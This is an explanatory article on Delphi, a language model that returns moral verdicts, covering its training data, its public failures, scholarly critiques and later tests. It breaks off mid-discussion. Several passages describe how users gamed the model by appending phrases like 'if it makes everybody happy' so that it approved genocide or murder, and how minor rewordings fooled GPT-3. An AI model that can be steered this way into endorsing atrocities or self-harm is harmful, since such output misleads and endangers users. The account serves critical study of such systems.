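# Critiques of automated moral judgment and the turn to measuring the values of language models

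## Moral verdict systems and the terms of the dispute

A moral verdict system is a language model that takes a described situation and returns a moral judgment, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". (A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict missing words.) Researchers began building such systems on a large scale in 2020 and 2021. The best known is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021. Its builders trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments mostly from crowdworkers, who are paid to label data item by item through an online platform.

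The builders had a practical reason for doing this. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that software already screens job applications and steers cars, and that such decisions carry moral weight whether or not anyone planned it. General-purpose language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 also pick up prejudices from their web training text. The builders argued that it was better to teach a model explicitly what people approve and disapprove of. Their critics doubted that the Norm Bank could teach ethics at all, and much of the dispute concerns an old distinction in philosophy.

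### Describing morals and prescribing them

Descriptive ethics is the study of what people judge right or wrong, while normative ethics is the study of what is right or wrong, whatever people think. "Most people in this building think it rude to run a blender at five in the morning" is a descriptive claim, and anyone can settle it by asking the residents. "You ought not to run a blender at five in the morning" is a normative claim. Asking the residents can't settle it, because they could all be mistaken. Someone has to give a reason for it, and someone else may have a better reason against it.

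Delphi's builders present their system as descriptive. They wanted to model what people commonly judge, and they disclaimed any attempt to lay down how people or machines ought to act, which they call "prescriptive" ethics (here, the same as normative ethics). They also describe their method as bottom-up, meaning that the model learns moral judgment from examples. A top-down system would apply stated principles, such as Kant's categorical imperative, the Golden Rule, or Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

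Jiang and colleagues gave two reasons for working from examples. First, language models of the time could not reliably apply an abstract rule to a messy case, especially when rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. Second, people have never agreed on the general principles of morality, so scientists who wrote some into a machine would be imposing their own. The team found a precedent in the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed presenting many people with many cases and looking for the pattern underlying their judgments. By 1971 Rawls also wanted principles of justice to correct those judgments, and the team accepts that a finished system would have to combine judgments about cases with general principles.

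Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, rejected the whole classification. To study moral opinion, a psychologist surveys different populations and reports what each judged. Delphi gives verdicts such as "it's wrong" on any situation a user types, and these are claims about how the world ought to be. Talat, Blix and colleagues concluded that Delphi is a normative system, and an inconsistent one. A set of norms that contains conflicting opinions contradicts itself, even though the same conflicts would improve a survey.

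Part of this seems too quick, because predicting a judgment is different from making one, just as forecasting a county's vote is different from voting. If everybody took "it's wrong" as short for "the people who labelled our data would probably call this wrong", Delphi would be a descriptive instrument, good or bad. But readers can't tell from the printed answer that it is meant this way, and Delphi's builders did not always treat it this way themselves. Talat and colleagues noticed that, in their tables of sample outputs, the builders marked the answers they themselves deemed "approximately correct". A purely descriptive model's answer can be correct only relative to some group of people, and here that group was just the few researchers who wrote the paper.

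### Five datasets of judgments

A verdict system needs many examples of people's moral judgments. By 2021, five usable collections existed. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, a team at Berkeley compiled one (ETHICS) and the other four came from the Allen Institute.

Social Chemistry 101, by Forbes and colleagues, is by far the largest of these collections, with about 292,000 rules of thumb over 104,000 situations. Crowdworkers read one-sentence situations and wrote rules that each join a judgment to an action, such as "it's rude" to "running the blender at 5am". The collection also has other labels, including the cultural pressure behind a rule and the presumed legality of the action.

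Moral Stories, by Emelin and colleagues, takes its rules from Social Chemistry. Crowdworkers then wrote a seven-sentence story around each rule, with a situation, an intention, a moral and an immoral way to act on it, and a consequence for each. In one item, the recorded verdict is "it's fine" when Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit the heavy bags after failing a big test.

Scruples, by Lourie and colleagues, draws on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. One part of it pairs actions and records which one annotators found less ethical. For example, they judged "telling people to be quiet" less ethical than "saying thank you".

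ETHICS, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Its scenarios cover five areas: justice, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), virtue ethics (of character), utilitarianism (of well-being) and commonsense morality. Delphi's builders used only the short commonsense morality scenarios, such as "I used the food with permission", which is labelled positive. Hendrycks and colleagues had deliberately left divisive subjects like mercy killing and capital punishment out of that part.

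Social Bias Frames, by Sap and colleagues, is a dataset of social media posts, also called the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Each post is labeled for whether it is offensive, whether its writer meant it to be, and which group it targets. Delphi's builders recast each post as the act of posting it. One of the resulting actions, "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women", has the label "bad".

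The five datasets overlap in their sources. Talat and colleagues pointed out that all five took at least some of their material from Reddit, and that the "Am I the Asshole?" forum supplied all or much of three: Scruples, Social Chemistry and, through Social Chemistry, Moral Stories. GeekWire reported that people were mistaken in thinking Reddit texts had gone into the Norm Bank, but the builders' own paper contradicts this. The confusion is understandable, because Social Chemistry took some of its situations from Reddit but its judgments from crowdworkers.

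### From datasets to training items

The builders then had to turn five differently shaped collections into one long list of questions with answers. The published counts of what came out are these:

| Source | Items in the Norm Bank | Kind of question it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1,449,134 | free-form and yes/no |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | free-form |
| Scruples | 28,296 | comparison of two actions |
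| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | free-form |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | free-form |

Social Chemistry therefore makes up about 87 percent of the whole. In the 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues give rounded figures of 1.5 million, 144,000, 28,000 and 21,000 for four of the sources. They set Scruples aside because they no longer regarded comparison as an intended use.

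The builders' software converted the rules using templates. For example, it turned the rule that it is okay to change plans if there's a good reason into four items: the bare action, the same action as a question ("Can I change plans if there's a good reason?"), the action with the situation that had prompted the rule, and a question containing both. All four carry the answer "it's okay". For yes/no items, the software kept a rule as a statement and also made a reversed copy. "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" gets the answer "yes, it's ok", and the copy beginning "It's wrong to turn down trips" gets "no, it's ok". The builders also varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza") so that small differences in wording would not affect the model's answers.

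The figure of 1.7 million, which nearly everyone who writes about Delphi repeats, is the number of training items, not the number of times a person made a judgment. A single Social Chemistry rule can supply six items. Dividing the item counts by the number of templates suggests that roughly 240,000 rules produced the 1.45 million items and about 12,000 stories produced the 144,000. That is still a lot of human judgment, but several times less than 1.7 million.

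The wording of the verdicts needs similar caution. Crowdworkers wrote the verdicts in Social Chemistry, but ETHICS and Social Bias Frames recorded only a category, so the builders drew phrases such as "it's bad" at random from lists they had written by hand. They also derived the phrases for Moral Stories from its categories. As a result, in roughly 193,000 items, no crowdworker chose the words that the model learned to produce.

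There is also some doubt about how many of the items concern morality. Talat and colleagues picked out Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy ("it's bad"), which looks like medical advice, and its verdict on drinking coffee as a Mormon ("you shouldn't"), which looks like a religious rule. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues defend including judgments on a wide range of social behaviour by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That defence works well enough for rudeness in libraries but is harder to apply to an allergy.

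### The model, and one query from start to finish

Delphi began as T5, a language model from Google with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. T5 takes text in and gives text out, whatever the task. Lourie and colleagues had already trained a copy of it further on six sets of common-sense questions, about everyday physics and social situations among other things, and had called the result Unicorn. Delphi's builders started from Unicorn because moral judgment often depends on knowing how the world works. Nobody can say whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin without knowing what a live socket does. (When they later tried leaving the Unicorn stage out, it made only a small difference.)

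They then trained the model on the Norm Bank. Write *s* for a situation and *j* for the recorded judgment on it. The model assigns a probability *p*(*j* | *s*) to each possible answer given the situation, and training adjusts the parameters so as to make

Σ log *p*(*j* | *s*), summed over all the training items,

as large as possible. In other words, the recorded answer should come out as likely as it can on every item at once, and because of the logarithm the model loses most where it had given the recorded answer almost no chance. Talat and colleagues, who wrote the objective out in this form, had to presume it, because the builders had not yet released the details; it is the usual one for a model of this type. The builders used about 1.39 million items for training and held back the rest, about 280,000, for checking and testing. Training ran for 400,000 updates of 16 items each, and four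 passes through the data took some 72 hours on Google's specialised chips.

The recorded answers are this procedure's only source of information about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues concluded that a perfectly trained model could be expected, at most, to reproduce the spread of answers one would get by polling the people who supplied the data. Delphi, however, shows users a single answer rather than a spread. That answer matched the recorded one on more than nine in ten held-back items.

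Delphi answers in three modes. In yes/no mode, the user enters a statement, and the model classifies it by whether "general society" would agree and adds a few words. For example, it answers "women cannot be scientists" with "no, women can". In free-form mode, the user enters an action, a situation or a question, and the model returns "good", "bad" or "discretionary" (up to the individual), followed by a short phrase. In relative mode, the user enters two actions, and the model returns the more acceptable one. For example, it rates being late to class because of bad weather as more acceptable than being late because of a hangover.

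When someone types a free-form query such as "killing a bear" into the Ask Delphi website, the program adds a marker to show that the input is a single situation and not a pair. It then passes the text to the model as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model generates its output one token at a time, first the class and then the phrase, each enclosed in its own pair of tags. For this query the phrase is "it's wrong", which goes with the class "bad" in the builders' published examples. If the user adds "to save a child", the model processes the longer text from the beginning and gives "it's okay", which goes with "discretionary". If the user instead adds "to please a child", the model again gives "it's wrong".

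Delphi does not look anything up in the Norm Bank, which was used to train it, and has no written list of duties to consult. A person asked to explain the three verdicts would probably say that saving a life outweighs a prohibition on killing animals and that amusing somebody does not, but Delphi gives no explanation. Liwei Jiang, who led its design, told GeekWire that "we're not sure if we can exactly call it reasoning".

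The bear examples rule out the simplest explanation, that Delphi excuses any act when the query mentions a child. The second and third queries both mention a child and differ in only one verb, yet Delphi excuses only one of them. A model that excused any act described with the word "save" would still get all three right, but the journal version adds exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child, which Delphi also judges negatively. Delphi's builders selected all of these examples, though, and a handful of selected examples is weak evidence of how the system behaves in general.

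### The course of events

The paper and the demonstration website came out in October 2021; GeekWire dates the website to the 14th. The builders meant the website mainly for other researchers and included agree and disagree buttons to collect opinions on each verdict. It reached the public almost at once and received three million distinct queries within a few weeks. Many visitors thought the institute was setting up a new moral authority. The builders added disclaimers about the system's purpose and filters on its output.

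Talat and colleagues posted their response as a preprint (a paper released before peer review) in November 2021. By then the press had written about Delphi, and its more controversial answers were widely known. Others began to run experiments on the system. One such study, *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, examined which moral principles Delphi's answers follow and appeared in May 2022. In July 2022 Delphi's builders released a heavily revised version of their paper. By then the system had received more than four million queries. The same month, Talat and colleagues presented a peer-reviewed version of their critique at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, as *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*.

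Researchers kept using Delphi after general chatbots had overtaken it in public attention. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) audits Delphi's answers on divisive political issues in the United States. It concedes that ChatGPT would be a more natural system to audit, because Delphi is so narrowly focused on ethics, but treats Delphi as a convenient test case for the problem of fitting one model to a population that disagrees. Delphi's builders submitted their work to *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2023. The journal accepted it a year later and published it in 2025, more than three years after the Delphi website opened.

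### The objections

The complaints against Delphi come from several fields, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

- The average of many people's moral judgments tends to reflect the majority or the status quo, and that does not make it right.
- The annotators whose backgrounds are on record were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States, so their labels may not fit anyone else.
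- A line of text leaves out facts on which a moral judgment depends, a fault that goes by the name of context-stripping.
- Some linguists argue that a model trained on text alone learns the form of language, its observable marks and their patterns, without the meaning that connects those marks to anything outside language.
- *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* records a wider complaint about attempts at ethical training: the builders do not state which values they are putting in, and they mix values that conflict.
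- A machine is not an agent that anyone can hold responsible, and Talat and colleagues doubt that a moral judgment is worth much when nobody answers for it.
- People may give a machine's verdict an authority it has not earned.
- Among the concerns that *Apolitical Intelligence?* lists is that such systems can lock in existing prejudices and existing power, behind algorithms and commercial arrangements that outsiders cannot inspect.
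- Many of the verdicts were simply bad, and visitors to the website found within days that a few added words could turn a condemnation into an approval.

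## What the public found by questioning Delphi

Visitors to the Ask Delphi website asked whatever occurred to them, and each answer came with a link for sharing it on Twitter, so the surviving record is mostly what people thought worth sharing, plus what journalists and a few academics tried for themselves. Stephen Downes, a Canadian who writes about online learning, reported in *Ask Delphi* (2021), three days after the launch, that the answers were generally good, with some poor ones on trickier questions, and that the site had failed a few times under the load.

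People shared Delphi's poor answers much more widely than its good ones. The poor answers were wrong in different ways, which point to different faults in the system.

### Benefits that flipped a verdict

Delphi answered "Is genocide okay?" by saying it was wrong, but GeekWire reported that it said genocide was okay when the question ended with "if it makes everybody happy?" According to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021), adding a phrase of this kind would get Delphi to approve any immoral act. The claimed benefit could be small or entirely selfish. In AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?*, the blogger Janelle Shane described getting Delphi to condone crimes as serious as murder by adding "if I really want to". The Verge found that Delphi condemned drunk driving but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one".

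Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, acknowledge this fault in their 2025 paper. They use "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the unusual queries on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make. A person would see at once that the jobs don't outweigh the deaths.

*Can a machine learn morality?* (Metz, 2021), a New York Times article, reports the most disturbing example, which has the same form. A software developer asked Delphi whether she should die so that she wouldn't burden her friends and family, and Delphi answered that she should.

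These failures are closely related to the feature the builders were proudest of, Delphi's ability to change its verdict in response to a stated purpose, as in the bear examples. The Verge credited Delphi with this sensitivity (ignoring an "urgent" phone call was rude, ignoring one "when you can't speak at the moment" was okay) but pointed out that it also made the system easy to game. The genocide answers are what one would expect if an approving phrase pushed the verdict towards approval and the model didn't compare the size of the benefit with that of the harm.

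### Words that misled

The first version of Delphi classified violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as immoral. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, philosophers at the University of Pittsburgh, discussed this favourite example in an essay for the Carnegie Council, which works on ethics in international affairs. In their view, the crowdworkers had reasonably disliked violence, and Delphi lacked the common sense to distinguish harmful violence from harmless violence.

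People also added "without apologizing" to descriptions of innocent acts. Delphi labeled both making pancakes and standing still rude when the phrase was added. AI Weirdness got the same result with walking through a door and sitting in a chair, but not with being human or being Canadian. Shane charitably suggested that people who mention not apologizing have usually done something that called for an apology. That is quite a good guess about how people talk, but it doesn't show that making pancakes without apologizing is rude.

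Wording could also mislead Delphi into approval. The Verge reported that it called a white supremacist slogan about securing a future for white children "good". Most of the slogan's words have positive associations, and recognising what it stands for takes some knowledge of who uses it. Delphi also called "having an abortion" okay and "aborting a baby" murder. The Verge guessed that the second phrase is more common among opponents of abortion, so the model had learned their attitude along with their wording.

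### Quantities

Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, asked Delphi whether he should kill one person to save another, and it answered that he shouldn't. It answered that he should kill one to save 100, but that he shouldn't kill one to save 101. Metz opened his article with this exchange. The answers are hard to reconcile with any moral view, since anyone who accepts killing one person to save 100 has at least as much reason to accept it to save 101.

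Allen and Karlan's example about money is better known than Austerweil's question but, unlike that question, doesn't show that Delphi was inconsistent. They asked about spending various sums on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi called $15 reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 billion wasteful and $15 million okay. The answers look erratic in that order, which is how Allen and Karlan list them, but they are consistent because Delphi accepted the three smaller sums and called only the largest wasteful. Accepting $15 million is absurd and shows a poor grasp of money, and Allen and Karlan remark that less privileged parents might well feel that Delphi favoured the rich.

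### Groups of people

Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist at Carleton University, reported in Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) that Delphi answered "It's okay" to telling a Christian that God does not exist, but "It is wrong" to telling a Muslim the same thing. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) reported that Delphi said a white man walking towards you at night was okay, but that its answer for a black man was, in Futurism's words, "clearly racist".

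The feature that let users compare two situations did especially badly. It rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay, and being a white man as more acceptable than being a Black woman. The second comparison appears in *An ‘ethical’ AI trained on human morals has turned racist* (Dawson, 2021), an article for the magazine Dazed. The magazine also tested Delphi with the names of countries. Delphi called the United Kingdom and the United States "good" and France "nice", but Nigeria, Mexico and Iraq "dangerous" and Iran "bad".

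Such answers aren't always easy to interpret. Delphi called Russia "a great place to visit", which suggests that it was treating some of the names as travel destinations, so "dangerous" may be a crude travel warning rather than a moral verdict. That doesn't explain why it called Iran "bad". Davies took the Christian and Muslim pair as an example of bias inherited from the training data. He may be right, though some people would argue that the difference is justified because Muslims in the United States are a minority and face more hostility.

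The philosopher Patricia Churchland asked Delphi whether it was right to convict a man of rape on the evidence of "a woman prostitute", and Delphi answered that it was not. Metz called this contentious, to say the least. The answer may reflect contempt for the witness or a general caution about convicting on one person's word, but there is no way to tell which because Delphi gave no reasons.

### What the institute changed

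Accounts differ on how the Allen Institute first described the site. Downes copied a line calling Delphi "a computational model for descriptive ethics", Metz remembered a computational model for moral judgments, and Allen and Karlan wrote that the institute had billed it as a "moral machine". Downes's record is the earliest dated one, and it favours the builders. But the answers had a different tone. When a visitor asked whether to have an abortion, the site answered, "Delphi says: you should."

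The institute added a disclaimer within days. About a week after the launch, Futurism quoted a notice that the system was in beta (an unfinished release for testing) and that nobody should use it "for advice, or to aid in social understanding of humans". A further notice described Delphi's answers as guesses at what an average American might think. The comparison feature seems to have disappeared by 20 October, when The Verge published its article, although the institute hadn't confirmed this.

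The site then added a set of terms with three checkboxes, which visitors had to tick before asking anything. Dawson reported that the software had gone through three updates by 4 November. Allen and Karlan compared version 1.0 with version 1.0.4 and found that the potato verdict and some other laughable answers had disappeared. The new terms still included a warning that users could prompt Delphi into offensive statements, and the two philosophers found its output as laughable as before. Later in November, Metz noted that the site now called Delphi "a research prototype designed to model people's moral judgments", and that Delphi now "speculates" rather than "says".

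The institute (AI2) also wrote a blog post about the episode, in which, according to Allen and Karlan, the researchers conceded that they had made mistakes. The institute's December newsletter directed readers to the blog for the "lessons of Delphi" (AI2, 2021). GeekWire reported that the institute was changing how it reviews programs before releasing them to the public.

How far the changes went below the surface is harder to tell. The filters that GeekWire described alter what the site prints and leave the model as it was. Dawson put the question about genocide and happiness to the updated site and got "It's wrong", yet the answers about Nigeria and Iran come from the same article. Whoever repaired the famous example had not repaired the general fault. (The builders did later retrain a version of the model using some of the visitors' queries.)

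### The press

Much of the coverage was hostile. The Verge called Delphi "a fascinating project that's best understood as a cautionary tale". Futurism and Dazed both mentioned racism in their headlines. Dazed described Delphi as "turning" racist, which was wrong because Delphi did not learn from its visitors. Any prejudice they found was already there at launch.

The New York Times's coverage was more even-handed. Metz found Delphi "by turns fascinating, frustrating and disturbing" and quoted people with differing views. Ryan Cotterell, an AI researcher at ETH Zürich, told him that moral judgment "is not something that technology does very well". Churchland was somewhat impressed that Delphi could respond at all, but knew that a human ethicist would ask for more information first.

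Some coverage was favourable. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* called the system "an impressive step forward". The headline overstates the result, since most of the items behind the figure are everyday situations rather than dilemmas.

Two comments from these weeks don't depend on how often Delphi went wrong. Vox's *How well can an AI mimic human ethics?* (2021) said that the genocide answer was funny because the mistake was obvious, but that later systems would stop making stupid mistakes and the remaining ones would be much harder to notice. Mike Cook, in a tweet that both Shane and Dawson quoted, wrote that there was "no possible 'working' version" of such a system. If he's right, correcting every bad answer on the list would make no difference, but the list doesn't provide the argument his claim needs.

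### How much the examples prove

A single genuine output proves that a system can produce it, but the evidence for the main patterns is stronger. Several people reported the "without apologizing" effect with different actions, and Delphi's builders accept that it went wrong over genocide. Nobody can reasonably dismiss these patterns as forged screenshots or a single unlucky query.

The published examples don't show how often Delphi failed. The articles reprint a few dozen of the three million queries from the first weeks, and people chose those because they were shocking or funny. People had little reason to post an ordinary answer, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend". Even a matched pair, such as the Christian and the Muslim, is weaker evidence if the person who published it first tried twenty pairs that came out equal, and readers can't know whether that happened.

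The closest figure to a failure rate comes from GeekWire, which reported that Delphi agreed with human judgment 92.1 percent of the time in the lab but only "a little over 80%" of the time in public use. GeekWire doesn't explain how the second figure was calculated. If it held for all three million queries, somewhat under 600,000 answers would have been wrong by the raters' standard, and the viral examples would not have been rare exceptions. But visitors wrote many of those queries to make the system fail, so the figure can't be applied to people asking in good faith.

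A systematic test by Delphi's builders gave a much lower figure. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 8,094 statements, each saying that a particular group of people has a particular human right, and it failed to affirm 1.3 percent of them. It affirmed every right for every gender and sexual orientation on the list. This doesn't refute the viral examples about gay people, which came from the comparison feature rather than from plain statements about rights. Together, the results suggest that Delphi has no single failure rate, because the rate depends heavily on the question and the mode.

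The examples are also hard to check because Delphi's answers changed from time to time. Regular users noticed this, and Metz explained that it happened whenever the institute updated the software. A reader who tried the potato question in version 1.0.4 would have seen nothing objectionable in the answer. Allen and Karlan gave version numbers, which makes their account more useful than most.

### Hostile users and Microsoft's Tay

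Delphi's builders replied that people had set out to break the system. In the blog post, as Allen and Karlan report it, the researchers admitted surprise at how adversarial people on the internet would be. Their reply has some merit, since they had trained Delphi on everyday situations, and people don't ordinarily ask whether genocide is all right if it creates jobs. But Delphi also failed on inputs that weren't attacks, such as the name of a country, and a person in despair could sincerely ask the question about being a burden to friends and family.

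Allen and Karlan argued that the builders should have expected this, because Microsoft had released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and had to withdraw it within 24 hours over its racist and sexist tweets. They wrote that anyone even half familiar with that story should have realised that some version of it would happen again. They seem to be right, and the builders had less excuse than most because their own paper had catalogued many of Delphi's possible biases before the public found them. Karlan gave them credit for that in comments to Futurism. Liwei Jiang told Futurism that the beta version was meant to "highlight the wide gap" between the moral reasoning of machines and of humans. If so, the hostile visitors were using the site as intended, and it is odd that the builders were surprised by them.

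Allen and Karlan acknowledge that the comparison with Tay is limited, because Tay learned from its users in real time and Delphi did not. They give this as a reason why Delphi never got quite as bad. It also leaves Delphi's builders with less of an excuse than Microsoft, which could blame Twitter users for teaching Tay some of what it posted. Delphi's visitors could only bring out what it had already learned in training.

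## Tests that change the wording or the context

Visitors to the Ask Delphi website usually changed several things at once and shared the answers that amused or appalled them. In a controlled test, a researcher changes only one thing about a situation and counts every answer. The verdict should change if the researcher adds a morally important fact but not if they only rephrase the same facts, and a system can pass one of these tests while failing the other.

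### What one sentence leaves open

A verdict system has to interpret what a sentence describes before it can judge it morally. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, found an example of this difficulty in the Delphi paper itself. Delphi had rated "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger". If "with a cheeseburger" describes the stabbing, the cheeseburger is the weapon and is unlikely to injure anyone. If it describes the victim, somebody has stabbed a person who had a cheeseburger, and it's hard to see why that should be more acceptable than stabbing a person in a quarrel over one. Delphi's ranking makes sense only if the cheeseburger is the weapon, and its output doesn't show whether it interpreted the phrase that way.

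Ambiguous pronouns cause similar problems. In "Tom told Ben's wife that he was having an affair", Tom may be confiding in a friend about his own affair or exposing Ben's. Talat and colleagues quote Jacob Eisenstein, a researcher on language technology, who thought that nobody needs to discuss how a machine handles ethical ambiguity until it can handle linguistic ambiguity. That is a little strict, because people also misread sentences and still make moral judgments, though they can ask what the speaker meant.

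The word "should" is harder to deal with because it often looks clear. It is a modal verb, and its meaning depends on context that speakers usually leave unstated. Talat and colleagues give the example "should I do my homework?", which can concern the asker's desires (the bouletic reading), her goals (the teleological reading) or the rules she is under (the deontic reading).

Suppose a seventeen-year-old asks whether she should do her chemistry homework. She finds it tedious, her school requires it, and she has a place at a music college that won't look at her chemistry mark. If she is asking about her desires or her goals, the answer is no, because she would rather do almost anything else and the homework brings her no closer to the music college. If she is asking about the rules, the answer is yes. The answer changes with the meaning of her question while the facts stay the same, so an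 adviser who replies "you should" may be answering a question she didn't ask.

Talat and colleagues hold that only the question about rules could be an ethical one. Even that question may not be, since a school's rules aren't morality, and she could reasonably wonder whether she has any duty to obey them.

Delphi was trained on the Norm Bank, where the answer to a question such as "Should I yell at my co-worker?" is normally a social or moral judgment on the action. It therefore tends to treat "should I" as a request for such a judgment, even when a visitor asks about a career or a diet and is probably asking about her goals.

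### Facts that the sentence omits

An unambiguous sentence can still omit what someone judging the act would most want to know. Talat and colleagues find this problem, called context-stripping, in the usual form of Delphi's inputs. For example, "Stealing money if you are bored" doesn't specify who "you" is, so the thief could be a child taking money from his sister's piggy bank or an accountant emptying a pension fund.

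They also cite evidence that moral judgments depend on the medium as well as the amount of information. Kathryn Francis and colleagues (2016) presented moral dilemmas as text and as virtual-reality simulations in which people had to act, and people chose different solutions in the two settings. A system trained on judgments of text can therefore reproduce, at best, what people say when they read about a dilemma, which might differ from what they would do if they faced it. The experiment doesn't show that the readers were wrong, though, since people acting in a simulation aren't obviously better moral judges than people who read about a dilemma and think it over.

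Longer descriptions would help, but Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone can list in advance the facts a moral decision requires. Whether it is wrong to speak loudly in a library, for example, might depend on whether there is a fire, whether the speaker's companion is hard of hearing, or whether the library closed years ago. There is also no agreed way to tell whether a collection of situations is representative of all those that call for moral judgment.

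Delphi's free-form mode has a class for matters that are up to the individual but none for cases in which it would need to know more. Its builders could fairly reply that every adviser works from an incomplete account, and that an advice columnist can still give useful answers to letters that omit a great deal. But a columnist can write "it depends on whether he knew" when a letter leaves that out.

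### The 259 situations

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, tested whether added context would shift its verdicts in the way it shifted the judgments of human participants. They wrote 259 situations with added circumstances of varying complexity. For example, they expanded "mixing bleach with ammonia" to mixing them for an experiment, and then to doing so without goggles.

Delphi's verdicts shifted in the same direction as the participants' judgments every time. When the size of the shift had to match as well, agreement fell to 74.5 percent. Delphi also outperformed GPT-3 by 16.1 percent in accuracy on these situations.

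Delphi's builders published some impressive verdicts. The system called throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meat ball rude. It called riding on someone's coat-tails okay "as you learn the ropes" and wrong "as you take the credit", so it handled three idioms in two short queries. It also judged it rude to speak loudly in a library because you had lied to others that the library was on fire, which a system would get wrong if it excused noise whenever a query mentioned a fire.

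A system can still give wrong verdicts with a perfect score on direction. Suppose people think an act is mildly bad, but fine with a good excuse. A system that calls the act "monstrous" without the excuse and "bad" with it has shifted in the right direction but is wrong both times.

The lower figure matters more, because the size of a shift determines whether an excuse is good enough. Creating jobs counts in favour of most things, but Delphi gave it far too much weight in its notorious mistake about genocide and jobs. A system that misjudges the size of the shift about one time in four could easily make the same kind of mistake.

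The test also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is knowing which facts matter. The builders wrote those facts into the queries, but a user who doesn't realise that a fact matters will leave it out. Because the additions changed the facts, the test couldn't show whether Delphi's verdicts would stay the same when only the phrasing changed. Its different verdicts on "having an abortion" and "aborting a baby" suggest that they sometimes wouldn't.

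### Asking for the missing fact

Several of Delphi's builders then worked on *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), which cites Talat and colleagues on the importance of context. The paper describes a program that responds to a situation with a provisional verdict from Delphi and a question for the user. Delphi then judges the situation again with the user's answer added.

Their opening example is offering someone a cup of coffee, which is courteous if the someone is a colleague and irresponsible if it is a toddler. "Who did you offer it to?" is therefore a useful question, and "When did you offer it?" mostly isn't. The training method turns this difference into a number:

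1. A question model writes a question about the situation.
2. An answer model invents two answers, one that would strengthen the usual verdict on the situation and one that would weaken it.
3. Another model merges each answer with the situation to make a single description, such as "refraining from doing something bad when you're angry".
4. Delphi assigns each description a probability of being bad, okay or good. Call the probabilities *P*ₛ for the strengthening answer and *P*𝓌 for the weakening one.
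5. The question model receives a reward equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between *P*ₛ and *P*𝓌, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

With *M* as the average of the two sets, the divergence is

½ Σ *P*ₛ log(*P*ₛ / *M*) + ½ Σ *P*𝓌 log(*P*𝓌 / *M*),

where each sum runs over bad, okay and good. It is zero when Delphi gives the same probabilities whichever answer it receives, and it grows as the two verdicts move apart. Training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) then adjusts the question model so that it writes more of the questions that earn high rewards.

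The model first learned from questions written by crowdworkers. For each of 6,425 situations, five people imagined that a colleague had come to them for advice and wrote down what they would want to ask. More than one of the five wrote exactly the same question in only 10 percent of the situations. Differences of wording explain some of this, since three of the five questions about tipping people decently were about the quality of the service. But the low overlap also fits the suspicion that nobody can specify the relevant context in advance.

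Pyatkin and colleagues tested ClarifyDelphi on 500 of the 6,425 situations, which they had set aside for testing. Crowdworkers first judged each situation, then said whether they could think of one answer to the system's question that would support their judgment and another that would reverse it. They could think of both for 44 percent of ClarifyDelphi's questions, the highest share among the systems compared. The figure was 37 percent for a model that always asked a "why" question and 34 percent for the question model without the reinforcement learning. Because simply asking "why" did fairly well, the results suggest that the most useful missing fact is often a motive.

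The method is somewhat circular because Delphi's own probabilities set the reward. Training therefore favours questions whose answers would change Delphi's verdict, whether or not they should change a person's judgment. For example, if mentioning a trivial benefit changes the verdict, a question that prompts such an answer will score well.

The results contain a sign of this problem. A rival method generated many questions and picked the one that divided Delphi's verdicts most. The imagined answers to its questions reversed Delphi's verdict 33 percent of the time, against 25 percent for ClarifyDelphi. But the human raters could think of answers that pointed both ways for only 35 percent of the rival method's questions. Pyatkin and colleagues accept that relying too heavily on Delphi's output can spread its errors.

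They also limited each conversation to three rounds because the merged descriptions started to get worse after that. Most of their crowdworkers were in the United States. Questions can't bring out facts that the user doesn't know or would rather not share.

Later work explored context without needing the user's answers. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write contexts that would make an action more or less acceptable, and to give a reason for each. Readers can then see what a verdict depends on, which is more useful than the verdict alone.

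### The same facts in other words

Researchers studied rewording in general-purpose language models. In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 items from the commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark, which had also supplied some of Delphi's training data. With a new way of writing the prompt, GPT-3 labelled the items more accurately than "masters" on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, crowdworkers whom the platform rates as more reliable.

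The team then tried to make GPT-3 fail. They found it easy to write minor rewordings that did not really change a scenario's meaning but led GPT-3 to label it wrongly, according to *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, a summary on the website of Imbue, the AI company where the team worked.

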